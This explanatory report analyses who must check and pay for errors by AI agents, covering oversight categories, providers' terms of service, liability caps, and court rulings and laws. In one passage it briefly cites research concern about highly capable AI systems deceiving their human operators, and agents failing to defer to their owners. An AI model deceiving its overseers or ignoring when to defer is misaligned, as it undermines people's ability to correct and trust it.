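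**A licensed professional must catch the errors.** This duty comes with the licence, and the evidence for it is a professional rule or a law. A vendor's claim that its product is reliable does not remove the duty. A lawyer or doctor must exercise professional judgement over the agent's work, and the provider would have to give them access to whatever they need to do so, such as the source behind a statement. The closest equivalent in driving is the trained safety driver of a test vehicle, although a professional may also have to answer to a regulator.

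A product does not belong in this category just because its users are experts. One ExxonMobil system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas operations. Zheng and colleagues rate it as capable of carrying out tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it advise. Nobody can check its answers against an outside record, and an engineer cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. As the paper describes it, the engineers' duty comes from company policy, so the system belongs in the next category unless a licensing rule also applies.

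**The deployer must catch the errors.** An organisation's own policy, a contract or a law aimed at businesses can create this duty. A shop that offers its customers an agent would also belong here if the customers don't have to check what the agent does. The deployer must set the agent's limits, give somebody the time and authority to review its work, and be able to reverse mistakes.

Another ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole job, but a human supervisor approves the consequential repairs because a bad one could corrupt other data. The supervisor checks them as an employee, so the duty is ultimately the company's. Koopman's road-testing mode works similarly.

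A provider would owe the deployer information about the agent, because the deployer usually cannot inspect the underlying model. Deployers often have little such information. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 products and found that the developers of 25 had disclosed no internal safety results.

**The provider must catch the errors.** A product belongs in this category only if a contract or law obliges the provider to find and correct the agent's errors, without requiring the customer to look for them. The user still has to give accurate instructions and pass on complaints. The provider would have to monitor the agent continuously, correct errors promptly and, if it has also promised this, pay compensation. Britain's "authorised self-driving entity" is a partial model, since it must ensure that a vehicle continues to meet the legal test for self-driving.

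The evidence for this category is mostly proposals. Interface would place greater liability on developers and providers at its highest level of autonomy, and the deposit scheme described earlier would have providers back specific promises with money. But both proposals mainly address who pays for errors. A provider that guarantees payments might decide that refunding two wrong ones a month is cheaper than catching them in advance. It would then bear the loss without accepting any duty to check.

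### The invoice agent and ChatGPT

In the building firm, the owner is both the user and the deployer, so those two categories coincide.

| Arrangement | Who must catch errors | Evidence | What the owner must do | What the provider would owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each payment | The user | The agent cannot pay without her approval | Consider 200 requests a month, each before the money moves | The invoice and purchase order alongside each request, and no payment if she does not answer |
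| Review a monthly summary | The user | The contract requires a review | Search 200 completed payments and report mistakes | Enough detail to reveal a duplicate, and a way to dispute a payment |
| Guaranteed payments | The provider, if it promises to look for errors as well as pay for them | A guarantee with no checking condition | Keep purchase orders accurate and forward complaints | Detection, correction and refunds |

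Unlike the autonomy scales, this grouping puts the summary with the approvals, because the owner must catch the errors in both. She would also need to know whether she checks for errors before or after the money moves.

If the firm grew and hired a bookkeeper to run the agent, the bookkeeper would become the user and the firm would remain the deployer. She might do the same checks the owner used to do, but they would now be part of her job, and the firm would be responsible for giving her enough time to do them.

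Autonomy can vary widely within one product. Staufer and colleagues rated ChatGPT's ordinary chat at the lowest of the five autonomy levels and its "deep research" mode at levels 3 to 5. ChatGPT Agent, which operated websites for its user, ranged from level 2 to level 4 and needed approval for sensitive steps such as checkout.

By these controls alone, someone who asks ChatGPT to improve an email and then sends it herself is doing the work and checking a suggestion. When the agent fills a shopping basket and asks for approval, she is the decider and must catch its errors. Some agents, including ChatGPT Agent, also offered a "watch mode" that let the user follow critical actions live, which makes her more like a supervisor. If she is a lawyer and the email is advice to a client, her professional duty applies however she uses the agent.

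These changes can happen within a single conversation. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will trigger consequential real-world actions.

### Shared duties and changing modes

Many real arrangements don't fit neatly into these categories. HubSpot, a business software company, sells Breeze, which lets firms create their own agents by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues call such an agent a joint product of the platform and the business, in which neither side fully controls or sees what the other contributed. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of Breeze, and its customers cannot examine the model. Making the customer responsible for all the checking would ignore the errors that only HubSpot or its model supplier could detect.

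One answer is to assign the duty separately for each kind of error. The building firm's owner could be responsible for a wrong price in a purchase order, and the provider for a misread invoice. That would cover many cases but not vague instructions. Suppose the owner tells the agent to "pay the roofers what we owe them", and it pays an invoice she was disputing. Perhaps she should have been more precise, or perhaps the agent should have asked. Interface raises the same question but does not settle it. A classification can only record who is responsible under the contract, or that the contract doesn't cover the case.

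One product can change category between tasks, so it makes more sense to classify each mode than the whole product. Breeze should also be classified this way, because its agents require approval for actions by default but can run in the background without it when they start automatically, for example when a customer record changes. An employee who used to approve every action may not realise that colleagues have set up an automatic trigger and that nobody is approving the actions any more.

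A product's category can change while its software stays the same, because the provider can rewrite its terms. Feng and colleagues propose certificates stating an agent's maximum level of autonomy, which developers would have to renew when the agent's tools or surroundings change. A certificate stating who must check for errors would also need renewing when the contract changes. This would add paperwork, and a product with thirty modes could need thirty labels, which few people would read. Labeling only the actions that spend money, send messages or delete things might be enough, although that would miss errors in the advice people act on themselves.

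### Why capability still has to be measured

A buyer who looked only at who must catch errors could fail to notice that a product is dangerous. An agent that renames holiday photographs and one that can run commands on a hospital's network might both come with a promise that the provider will catch the errors. The hospital would need to know much more before giving the second agent access to its network.

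Naming a responsible party also does not undo the harm to the people affected. An agent from Lovable, whose product builds apps, wrote a security check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, more than 170 applications were released with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

An approval step may not make a powerful agent much safer. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that can do so only after its user approves. A safety test might rate the first as more dangerous, but if the second needs only one click, the risks are similar.

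Capability tests also help show what kind of checking a product needs. Morris and colleagues expect that general systems at the Expert level would make fewer mistakes on tasks but would bring other risks, such as job losses. At still higher levels, they worry about systems that deceive their human operators, which a reviewer looking for misread invoices would be poorly prepared to catch.

A user whose job is to answer when asked especially needs an agent that can tell when it is out of its depth. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a scale by Mirsky in which an agent reaches level 3 only if it can recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a human. The agents in that study could send email, run commands and manage files, but they appeared to belong at level 2 because they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. If the invoice agent had the same weakness,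 its owner could put little trust in a promise that it would ask whenever it was unsure, and she would have to watch it herself.

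## Whom do terms of service make responsible for an agent's mistakes?

Under the standard terms of the largest providers, the user is responsible for nearly everything an agent does. Loyal Agents (2026), a project on the duties that agents might owe their users, examined the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four made the user bear the risk of relying or acting on the product's output. Paying for a subscription made no material difference. OpenAI and X have since added wording specifically about software that acts for its users.

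The terms vary by country. OpenAI has separate terms for the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. The wording and figures below are mostly from US versions.

### Four kinds of clause

Users' duty to check an agent's work usually comes from a clause about accuracy. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (effective 1 January 2026) require users to evaluate output before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (effective 8 October 2025), users acknowledge that they should not rely on Claude's outputs or actions without independently confirming their accuracy. Microsoft tells users in its Copilot terms (effective 24 October 2025) to check information before making decisions or acting.

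Clauses like these suit a chatbot better than an invoice agent, which may already have paid the bill. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November 2026, address this situation for its personal agents, called dots. Users must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes giving clear instructions, setting limits, and reviewing what the agent does and sends. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to online terms, dates these duties to 30 September 2026. The clause does not specify how much review is appropriate for 200 invoices a month, so after a loss it would be easy to argue that the owner should have done more.

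A second kind of clause makes the agent's actions the user's own. Anthropic's terms define "Actions" as things Claude does on the user's behalf, such as operating software, and make the user responsible for all of them. Microsoft's Copilot terms make the user "solely responsible" for actions the user requests and for their consequences. OpenAI's users are responsible for what dots do, share and buy. Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* makes users responsible for Gemini's actions during a task, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". Users are therefore responsible even when the agent misunderstands their instructions.

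Social networks have similar clauses. According to X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), terms effective 9 October 2026 make users responsible for their use of X, including features that act autonomously for them. Meta changed the terms of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, after buying it. Moltbook users are now solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, according to AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Under such a clause, the owner of an invoice agent would be responsible for a bill the agent failed to pay.

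Providers also supply their services "as is", meaning they make no promise about quality. The law often reads certain promises into a sale, such as that a product is fit for its purpose. An "as is" clause tries to remove these promises, which are called implied warranties. OpenAI and Anthropic use the phrase, and so does Google (2026) in its general terms, effective 30 July 2026. Microsoft does much the same in its Copilot terms by refusing to promise that Copilot will work as intended. A customer whose agent misreads an invoice then has trouble arguing that the provider broke a promise, because the provider never promised that the agent would read invoices correctly.

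The fourth kind of clause limits what the provider pays if a customer has a valid claim anyway. It usually excludes some types of loss, such as lost profits, and caps the rest at the fees the customer paid over the previous six or twelve months, or at a small fixed sum if that is greater. Anthropic's terms also exclude direct losses, so its cap would matter mainly where the law does not allow a total exclusion. Google's limits do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded X's cap in May 2026, before the October revision.

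| Company | Terms | Who is responsible for the agent's actions | Most the company will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 January 2026, with service terms of 13 November 2026 | The user, who must also provide appropriate oversight | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic | 8 October 2025 | The user | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Google | 30 July 2026, plus help pages | The user, under the help pages | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater |
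| Microsoft (Copilot) | 24 October 2025 | The user, solely | No figure in the Copilot terms |
| X | 9 October 2026 | The user | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, as of May 2026 |

The accuracy clauses create a duty to check, while the other three kinds mostly decide who bears the loss. Almost nothing in these clauses depends on whether the user could have found the error. OpenAI's word "appropriate" might be an exception, since a user could argue that no appropriate amount of oversight would have revealed a particular mistake.

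### A $4,200 mistake

Suppose the building firm's owner pays $20 a month for her invoice agent, under terms like these. The agent pays the same $4,200 bill twice, and the supplier goes out of business. With that money gone, the firm cannot buy materials for its next job and loses $6,000 in profit, so the mistake costs her $10,200 in total.

She asks the provider to compensate her. The provider can reply that she agreed to review the agent's work and that the second payment counts as her own action. She points out that the monthly summary did not show the duplicate. But the provider supplied the agent "as is", so it never promised that the agent would recognise duplicates or that the summary would show them.

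If she overcame all of that, the exclusion of lost profits would remove the $6,000, and the cap would apply to the remaining $4,200. OpenAI's formula would limit her recovery to twelve months' fees, or $240. Google's formula gives the same figure, and Anthropic's gives $120. At best, she would recover a little over 2 per cent of her loss. On a free plan, the maximum would be $100 or $200.

Removing only one of these clauses would not help her much. A provider that promised accuracy but kept its cap would owe her at most $240, and one that dropped the cap without promising accuracy would have broken no promise she could sue over.

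Claiming even $240 may not be worth the trouble. OpenAI's terms require arbitration, a private alternative to court, for most disputes unless the customer opts out within 30 days of opening an account. Customers can still use small claims courts, but they cannot join a class action. Under X's new terms, customers also waive class actions and jury trials where the law permits, and most disputes from outside Europe must go to courts in Texas.

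She might also owe the provider money, because several of these contracts require the customer to indemnify the provider, which means covering its losses. Suppose the agent emails a supplier and wrongly accuses him of fraud, and he sues both her and the provider. Under Anthropic's and Microsoft's consumer terms, she would have to cover the company's losses from claims related to her use, including legal fees. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organisations, and Google only of business users who break the law or the terms. The liability caps apply only to what the provider owes the customer, so they don't limit what she might have to pay.

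### Shops, banks and platforms

In its terms, OpenAI tells users of dots to monitor their accounts and promptly raise any errors with their bank or payment provider. Microsoft tells Copilot shoppers to take complaints about a product to the merchant and complaints about a payment to the bank or card issuer. But merchants and payment companies have been writing their own terms.

The American retailer Target changed its terms in March 2026, ahead of the launch of a shopping assistant based on Google's Gemini. TechSpot reported that if a customer authorises the agent to act for her, its purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you", and took this to mean that she must pay even if the agent orders the wrong items. Futurism's *Damaged Goods* quotes a further clause that makes customers responsible for reviewing the agent's activity and promptly reporting anything outside the permissions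 they gave it. According to ConductAtlas (2026), Target also does not guarantee that an agent will act exactly as the customer intends.

The dispute depends on what the customer authorised. The building firm's owner may have authorised an agent to buy four boxes of screws, and it bought forty. Under Target's wording, authorising the agent is enough to make her responsible for the purchase, even though she didn't authorise forty boxes.

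A shop has good reason to want such wording, because it can end up bearing the loss from a disputed payment. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that card network rules generally protect cardholders from unauthorised transactions. The card issuer refunds the cardholder first. It can then pass the loss to the merchant's bank, and ultimately to the merchant, through a chargeback, unless the merchant has enough evidence that the payment was properly authorised. Nobody has yet settled what that evidence should be when an agent makes the purchase. A clause in the shop's terms might help, although it does not prove that the cardholder approved forty boxes. The firm expected that, without an accepted form of proof, merchants would rely on existing fraud controls, which tend to block agents altogether. JPMorgan Chase's decision to stop agents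 from shopping with its customers' card details also avoids the question.

Other companies in the chain also decline responsibility. The *Consumer Terms of Service* of Stripe, a payment company, make the customer responsible for purchases, not Stripe. Unity, which sells tools for making video games, treats an AI agent's breach of its terms through a customer's account as the customer's own act. If the owner's agent bought forty boxes through several such services, each company could point to a clause that makes her responsible for the purchase.

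In practice she would probably send thirty-six boxes back. A Target spokesperson said that customers could still try to return purchases as before. Meta's agent, Muse, offers more formal protection when it pays through Link, Stripe's checkout service. *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists free cover for lost or damaged items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. This could help a customer whose agent bought the wrong kettle, but it would be of little use to someone who had paid a duplicate invoice, because there would be nothing to send back. American Express's planned protection for agents' errors is closer to what she needs, though it comes with conditions.

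### What can a business negotiate?

Standard business contracts often state the user's duties more firmly than consumer terms do. A December 2025 version of Google's *Gemini Enterprise* terms for its Business Edition makes the customer "solely responsible" for configuring agents, authorising their access and supervising them, and for everything they do. Google's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience- Essentials Additional Terms of Service* also require the customer to decide whether an agent is fit for its purpose.

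According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI*, a briefing the law firm published on 9 February 2026, customers who don't negotiate hard usually bear the risk of what an agent does, even if they configured it correctly. One of the briefing's examples is an agent that wrongly authorises a payment to a supplier. Contracts often exclude liability for the losses that agents are most likely to cause, such as lost profits from a mispriced product. The remaining losses can easily exceed a liability cap based on subscription fees.

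Clifford Chance also finds that older contracts rarely give customers the rights they need to supervise an agent. A customer may be unable to see the agent's logs, stop it while it is working, or get the supplier's help with an investigation, yet may still have to explain the agent's behaviour to a regulator. Clifford Chance calls it an inherent contradiction that the customer is responsible for legal compliance while the supplier largely controls whether the agent behaves properly within its permissions.

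Some business contracts include an indemnity from the provider, but it generally covers a narrow risk. OpenAI will protect its API and enterprise customers if a third party claims that the output infringes intellectual property. This protection excludes beta and preview features, and it doesn't apply if, for example, the customer ignored the safety features, modified the output, or should have known that it was likely to infringe. Microsoft makes a similar commitment on copyright, and customers have to keep up with its conditions. SAMexpert, a software licensing consultancy, noticed that a June 2026 update removed a paragraph naming Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, as a covered product. Another Microsoft page still listed it as covered. Neither company's commitment would cover a wrong payment made by an agent.

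Customers who spend heavily with a supplier have the best chance of negotiating better terms, while buyers of off-the-shelf tools may have none. Clifford Chance suggests asking for warranties written for AI, broader indemnities, better cover for the excluded losses, higher liability caps, and rights to audit the agent and obtain explanations. It expects suppliers to offer more over time, as they did when businesses began renting software online. Meanwhile, it advises companies to limit what their agents can do and to require human review of important decisions, so a business that cannot improve its contract will still have to do the checking itself.

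Guarantees of an agent's results are hard to find. Loyal Agents looked for terms in which a provider voluntarily accepted defined duties, such as care, loyalty or asking for confirmation, and found them for none of the four consumer products. OpenAI's standard business agreement also states that the company and its customer are not each other's agents. Under that agreement, OpenAI can sell a customer an AI agent without becoming the customer's legal agent, a role that ordinarily carries duties of loyalty and care.

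Loyal Agents notes that a company building a product on one of these models can make its own promises, even if the model's supplier makes none. The maker of the invoice agent could guarantee every payment. But if a fault in the model caused duplicate payments, the maker would owe its customers the full amount and might recover very little from the supplier.

### What the advertising promises

The Copilot terms describe the product as "your personal AI companion" and later as being for "entertainment purposes only". After the second phrase caused a controversy, Microsoft dismissed it as outdated language from when the product was part of Bing, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*. That explanation has some merit, since companies often leave old wording in long documents. But when Microsoft revised the terms in October 2025, it added sections on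 shopping and on the actions Copilot takes for its users, and still kept a warning not to rely on Copilot for anything important.

Google's advertising for Gemini's Android feature is more open about the user's job, though only in the small print. The feature can order food or groceries while the customer does something else on the phone. Google promotes the ability to follow its progress and stop it, and adds in a footnote, "Supervise closely, interrupt when needed." Close supervision would leave the customer little time to do anything else. The help page for another Google agent, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, advises people to avoid tasks involving information or actions that they find sensitive, which for many people would include paying bills.

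In its announcement, Meta presents Muse as an agent that "actually does the work" and that anyone can use without technical experience. Muse can keep working after its user closes the app. Meta also explains that Muse asks before sending an email or making a purchase, keeps a full record of its actions, and lets people choose which accounts it can access. A reader of the whole announcement would understand that users have decisions to make, but not who pays if a user approves a mistake, except for purchases that Link protects.

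At Muse's launch, Meta's executives acknowledged that asking people to approve every small action can lead them to approve requests reflexively, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported. Muse therefore carries out some lower-risk tasks with permission the user gave earlier. This probably makes each remaining request more noticeable, but it also means that users will catch some errors only afterwards, or not at all.

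Advertisements mostly describe capabilities. The duty to check is in the contract, a help page or a footnote, and may be spread across several documents. A ChatGPT subscriber with a dot has to read the general terms and the service terms, and a third set if she pays through ChatGPT Wallet.

### Why providers write terms this way

Providers have reasonable arguments for limiting what they promise. They often cannot know what a customer is trying to achieve. Two payments of $4,200 to the same roofer might be a mistake or two instalments, and the customer, who knows which, may never have told the agent. The same agent might also sort a student's holiday photographs and process a company's payroll, where an error that would be trivial among the photographs could be ruinous.

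The user also decides what the agent may access. OpenAI's clause on dots begins with the point that users choose the access, authority and instructions they give. Muse's users can limit permission to a single task, service or transaction, or to a period of time. If the provider had to pay for every loss, customers would have less reason to set sensible spending limits, and a dishonest customer could give vague instructions and then claim a refund for any purchase she regretted.

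Anthropic states explicitly in its terms that it would not offer its services on those terms without the limits on liability. The invoice example shows a financial reason why this might be true. Two wrong payments a month, at $4,200 each, come to $8,400, which is 420 times a $20 subscription. Most suppliers would return a duplicate payment if asked. But if 5 per cent of that money were lost for good, a full guarantee would cost the provider $420 a month. The provider would have to charge at least 21 times as much, refuse customers with large invoices, or stop selling the agent. Clifford Chance accepts that customers often face a trade-off between a product's price and a fair division of liability.

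These arguments are stronger for some errors than for others. A provider can't be expected to know that the owner was disputing a bill, but it can recognize that its agent misread $420 as $4,200 without knowing her purposes. Her choice of permissions doesn't explain that error either, since she gave the agent permission to read invoices and it read one incorrectly. Some agents also have a good deal of information about what their users want. Meta, for example, advertises that Muse can learn from conversations and remember details that a person mentioned only once.

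A provider's design choices partly determine how much it can see. Meta plans a version of Muse for later in 2026 that encrypts the user's data and conversations with a key only the user holds, so Meta cannot read them. That would protect the user's privacy but prevent Meta's staff from checking the agent's work for mistakes. Any checking by the provider would have to happen automatically, inside the encrypted system.

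The cost argument also applies more to liability than to the duty to check. Software can cheaply compare each new invoice with earlier ones for the same delivery, without anyone at the provider reading the owner's accounts. A provider could commit to this check in its contract and still cap what it pays when the check misses a duplicate.

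## Do courts and legislatures accept that allocation?

Courts and legislatures accept that allocation only partly. A contract can divide losses between the provider and the customer who agreed to it. It cannot take away the rights of people who never agreed to it, or override consumer rights that a legislature has made mandatory. In two cases, one Canadian and one German, companies lost after arguing that people could have checked what an AI system told them. Both cases were about statements, though, and the law on an agent that buys the wrong thing for its own user is less developed. Parts of that law favour the shop and the provider.

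### What a contract can settle

In the earlier example, the supplier whom the agent wrongly accused of fraud by email has signed nothing, so he can sue the building firm's owner, the provider or both, whatever their contract says. If he wins against the provider, an indemnity clause may let the provider recover the money from the owner, but the provider bears the loss if she cannot pay. The law firm FKKS likewise says that contracts between businesses and AI vendors do not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may scrutinise a disclaimer from a company that designed or controlled the agent in practice.

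*Mobley v. Workday* shows how someone who is not an AI vendor's customer can bring claims against it. Workday sells employers software for screening job applicants. A federal court in California let discrimination claims go ahead on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools. The court has not found that Workday discriminated, but the ruling suggests, as FKKS notes, that an AI vendor can face direct liability alongside the company that uses its product.

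Consumer law also limits what the parties can agree. In the EU, an unfair term in a standard consumer contract does not bind the consumer. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that consumers pay for must be of satisfactory quality and fit for its purpose, and a seller cannot avoid this requirement with an "as is" clause. American law is less protective and varies by state, although a court can refuse to enforce a term it finds unconscionable. Most of these rules would not help the building firm's owner, because she bought the agent for her business.

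### Did people have to check what the AI told them?

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt paid 1,630 Canadian dollars for flights there and back and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the refund. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

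British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected three arguments from Air Canada in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, and that its tariff, the contract governing its fares, protected it. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot's answer. It found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable and said the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. Air Canada had to pay $812, including interest and fees.

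The contract argument failed on the much narrower ground that Air Canada never produced the tariff. The tribunal therefore did not decide whether a clause telling customers to verify the chatbot's answers would have protected the airline, which is the most important question for the accuracy clauses that AI providers use. The decision also carries little weight as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, and Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list of lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

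The German case dealt more fully with the argument about checking. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, had associated two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. The software had confused them with other companies, and none of the pages it linked to made these claims. In June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich ordered Google to stop spreading the claims, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

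Google told the court that users could check the summaries by following the links, and that people generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement through further research does not normally remove liability for making it. It compared the summaries to a newspaper teaser, for which a publisher is liable even if readers never open the full article. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if people generally recognised it as unreliable.

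The court also said that only Google could check the summaries, at least by comparing them with the pages they drew on. A patient reader could make the same comparison, but only after Google had published the summary, and the publishers could not make readers do it. Suing the linked websites would not have helped the publishers either, because those sites had never made the false statements.

German courts have protected ordinary search engines from this kind of direct liability. Natali Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam quoted by PPC Land, says one of the Munich court's reasons was that people need search engines to navigate the internet but do not need AI summaries. She also calls the decision preliminary. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the decision is a temporary injunction that awards no damages, and that Google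 said it would appeal.

### From statements to actions

Neither ruling settles who is responsible for an agent's actions. In both cases a company addressed the public through its own AI, and the people harmed had no control over the system. The person harmed by the invoice agent is its own user. She chose it, gave it her card and agreed to review its work, so its provider has arguments that Air Canada and Google did not have. *Moffatt* would help her more if a shop's chatbot had quoted her the wrong price.

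Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company answers for its human staff. That works well for an airline's chatbot, but it is less clear who deploys a shopping agent. Schneier asks whether Visa, which is building such agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility for a purchase the customer did not want. A court could accept his principle and still decide that the customer deployed the agent and must pay for the purchase.

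One US court has ruled on an agent's actions, but not on who pays when an agent makes a mistake, such as buying the wrong item. Perplexity's Comet logged in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request and shopped for them. In March 2026 a federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. FKKS reports that the court found Comet had the users' permission but not Amazon's, and that Amazon was likely to succeed under the federal hacking statute and its California counterpart. The users' consent therefore did not protect Perplexity from Amazon. By June the case was before the Ninth Circuit.

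### When does an agent's purchase bind its user?

The main American rules on software that makes contracts come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means of starting or responding to transactions without a person's review. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew about it. Under the Act's official comments, the program is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

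If the building firm's owner tells her agent to buy four boxes of screws at $30 each and it orders forty, she probably has a contract for $1,200 instead of $120. The shop saw an ordinary order from her account. She can argue that she never authorised forty, and the Act leaves much of that argument to other law. FKKS expects courts to borrow from the rules on human agents, which recognise several kinds of authority:

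- **Actual authority** comes from her instructions and settings. It can also be implied, for example if she has let the agent choose quantities for months without objecting.
- **Apparent authority** exists if something she did led the shop reasonably to believe that the agent could place the order.
- **Ratification** happens afterwards, if she knowingly accepts the benefit of an order she did not authorise. Using all forty boxes would probably count.

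The comparison with human agents is imperfect because a human agent must agree to act for someone, and software cannot agree in the ordinary sense. According to FKKS, there is no settled answer to when a consumer's AI agent binds her.

The Act also lets an individual undo a mistake she makes while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that program gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. She must notify the other side promptly, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have used or benefited from it. Parties cannot remove this right by contract, so she would keep it even if a shop's terms treated every order as authorised.

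How much this helps depends on who made the error. If the owner herself types 40 instead of 4 into the shop's automated ordering system, and the system places the order immediately, she can undo it as long as her crew has not started using the screws. If the system shows her the total and asks her to confirm, she loses this right because she had a chance to correct the mistake.

If her own agent makes the mistake, the rule may not apply, because it covers an error "made by the individual". She could reply that it would be strange to treat the order as her act and the mistake in it as somebody else's. The shop might then point to a confirmation page, which her agent clicked through in a fraction of a second without showing her. The drafters had little reason in 1999 to consider whether a page shown only to software gives a person an opportunity to correct an error.

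Outside that rule, the shop's contract and the ordinary law of mistake apply. A buyer can seldom cancel because of her own mistake unless the seller caused it, the seller had reason to know of it, or enforcing the bargain would be unconscionable. A shop would have no reason to suspect a mistake in a builder's order for forty boxes, but it might if the order were for forty thousand. These rules apply between the owner and the shop. Any claim she has against the agent's provider still depends on the provider's terms.

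### What do card and bank protections cover?

US payment law mainly protects people against unauthorised use of their accounts by other people. A credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised charges. A charge is unauthorised if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. The limit also applies to business cards, although an issuer can agree different terms with an organisation that has ten or more employee cards.

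This protection is hard to apply to the forty boxes. If the agent is just the owner's tool, she made the purchase herself. If the law treats the agent like an assistant to whom she lent her card, it probably had at least apparent authority. She would have a better case if a criminal took over the agent and bought gift cards with it, since she would not have authorised the purchase or received anything from it.

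Consumers can also dispute billing errors on a credit card, such as a wrong amount or goods that never arrived, within 60 days of the statement. If a shop receives an order for forty boxes and delivers forty, there is probably no billing error. A consumer whose agent paid the same bill twice would have a stronger claim, because the second payment bought nothing. But the federal billing-error rules cover only consumer credit, so the building firm would have to rely on its card issuer's own rules.

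Bank transfers are riskier. Federal rules limit a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers to $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card or other means of access within two business days of learning of the loss or theft. After that, the limit rises to $500, and someone who ignores a statement for more than 60 days may lose all protection for later transfers. These rules give account holders a strong reason to check their statements.

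Under the same rules, a customer who gives another person access to her account is fully liable for that person's transfers, even those that exceed what she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. The regulators wrote this with relatives and colleagues in mind. A bank could plausibly apply it to an AI agent with the customer's login, although a program is not a "person" and the text doesn't mention programs. Business accounts fall under separate state laws, which generally hold the customer to a payment order that the bank verified through an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure.

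These protections may be less useful than customers expect. In *Can You Get Your Money Back*, Bramwell (2026) calls the legal protections for agents' financial mistakes "murky". American Express's planned cover for agents' errors would go further than the federal limits, but it is only the company's promise.

### Laws against shifting the blame

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. If the supplier who was wrongly accused of fraud sued in California, neither the provider nor the building firm could use the defence that the agent had acted on its own.

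The provider and the owner could still blame each other. AB 316 preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The provider could argue that the owner should have read the email before it went out, and she could argue that the product sent it without showing her. The statute applies to people who use AI as well as companies that build it, so it removes an excuse from the owner too. It does not create a new claim, so a plaintiff must still prove the case under some other law.

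The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further, but only for certain kinds of harm. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers long disputed whether that directive covers software. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

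Under the new directive, a company cannot limit or exclude this liability towards an injured person by contract, so a $100 liability cap would not limit a valid claim. The directive also helps when the company holds all the records. Courts can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if it refuses.

But the directive would not cover the duplicate payment, because it excludes purely financial losses. It covers individuals for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not for property used exclusively for professional purposes or data used professionally. A family could have a claim if an agent turned off their heating in January and the pipes burst and flooded the house, or if it deleted their photographs. For a double payment, the customer would have to rely on contract law and other national rules. In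 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made some fault-based claims over AI easier to prove.

Under the directive, a court may still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage, so the manufacturer could point out that the family ignored three alerts about the heating. The contract clause cannot remove the manufacturer's liability, but the product's instructions to its users may affect how much they recover.

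### What officials and legislators are proposing

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objects to talk of "rogue" agents. The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and its powers do not depend on what a customer agreed to. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Ferguson said that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody would ask what to do about the tool (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). He wants to rely on existing law before considering new powers. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), he added that when companies have claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it was following instructions.

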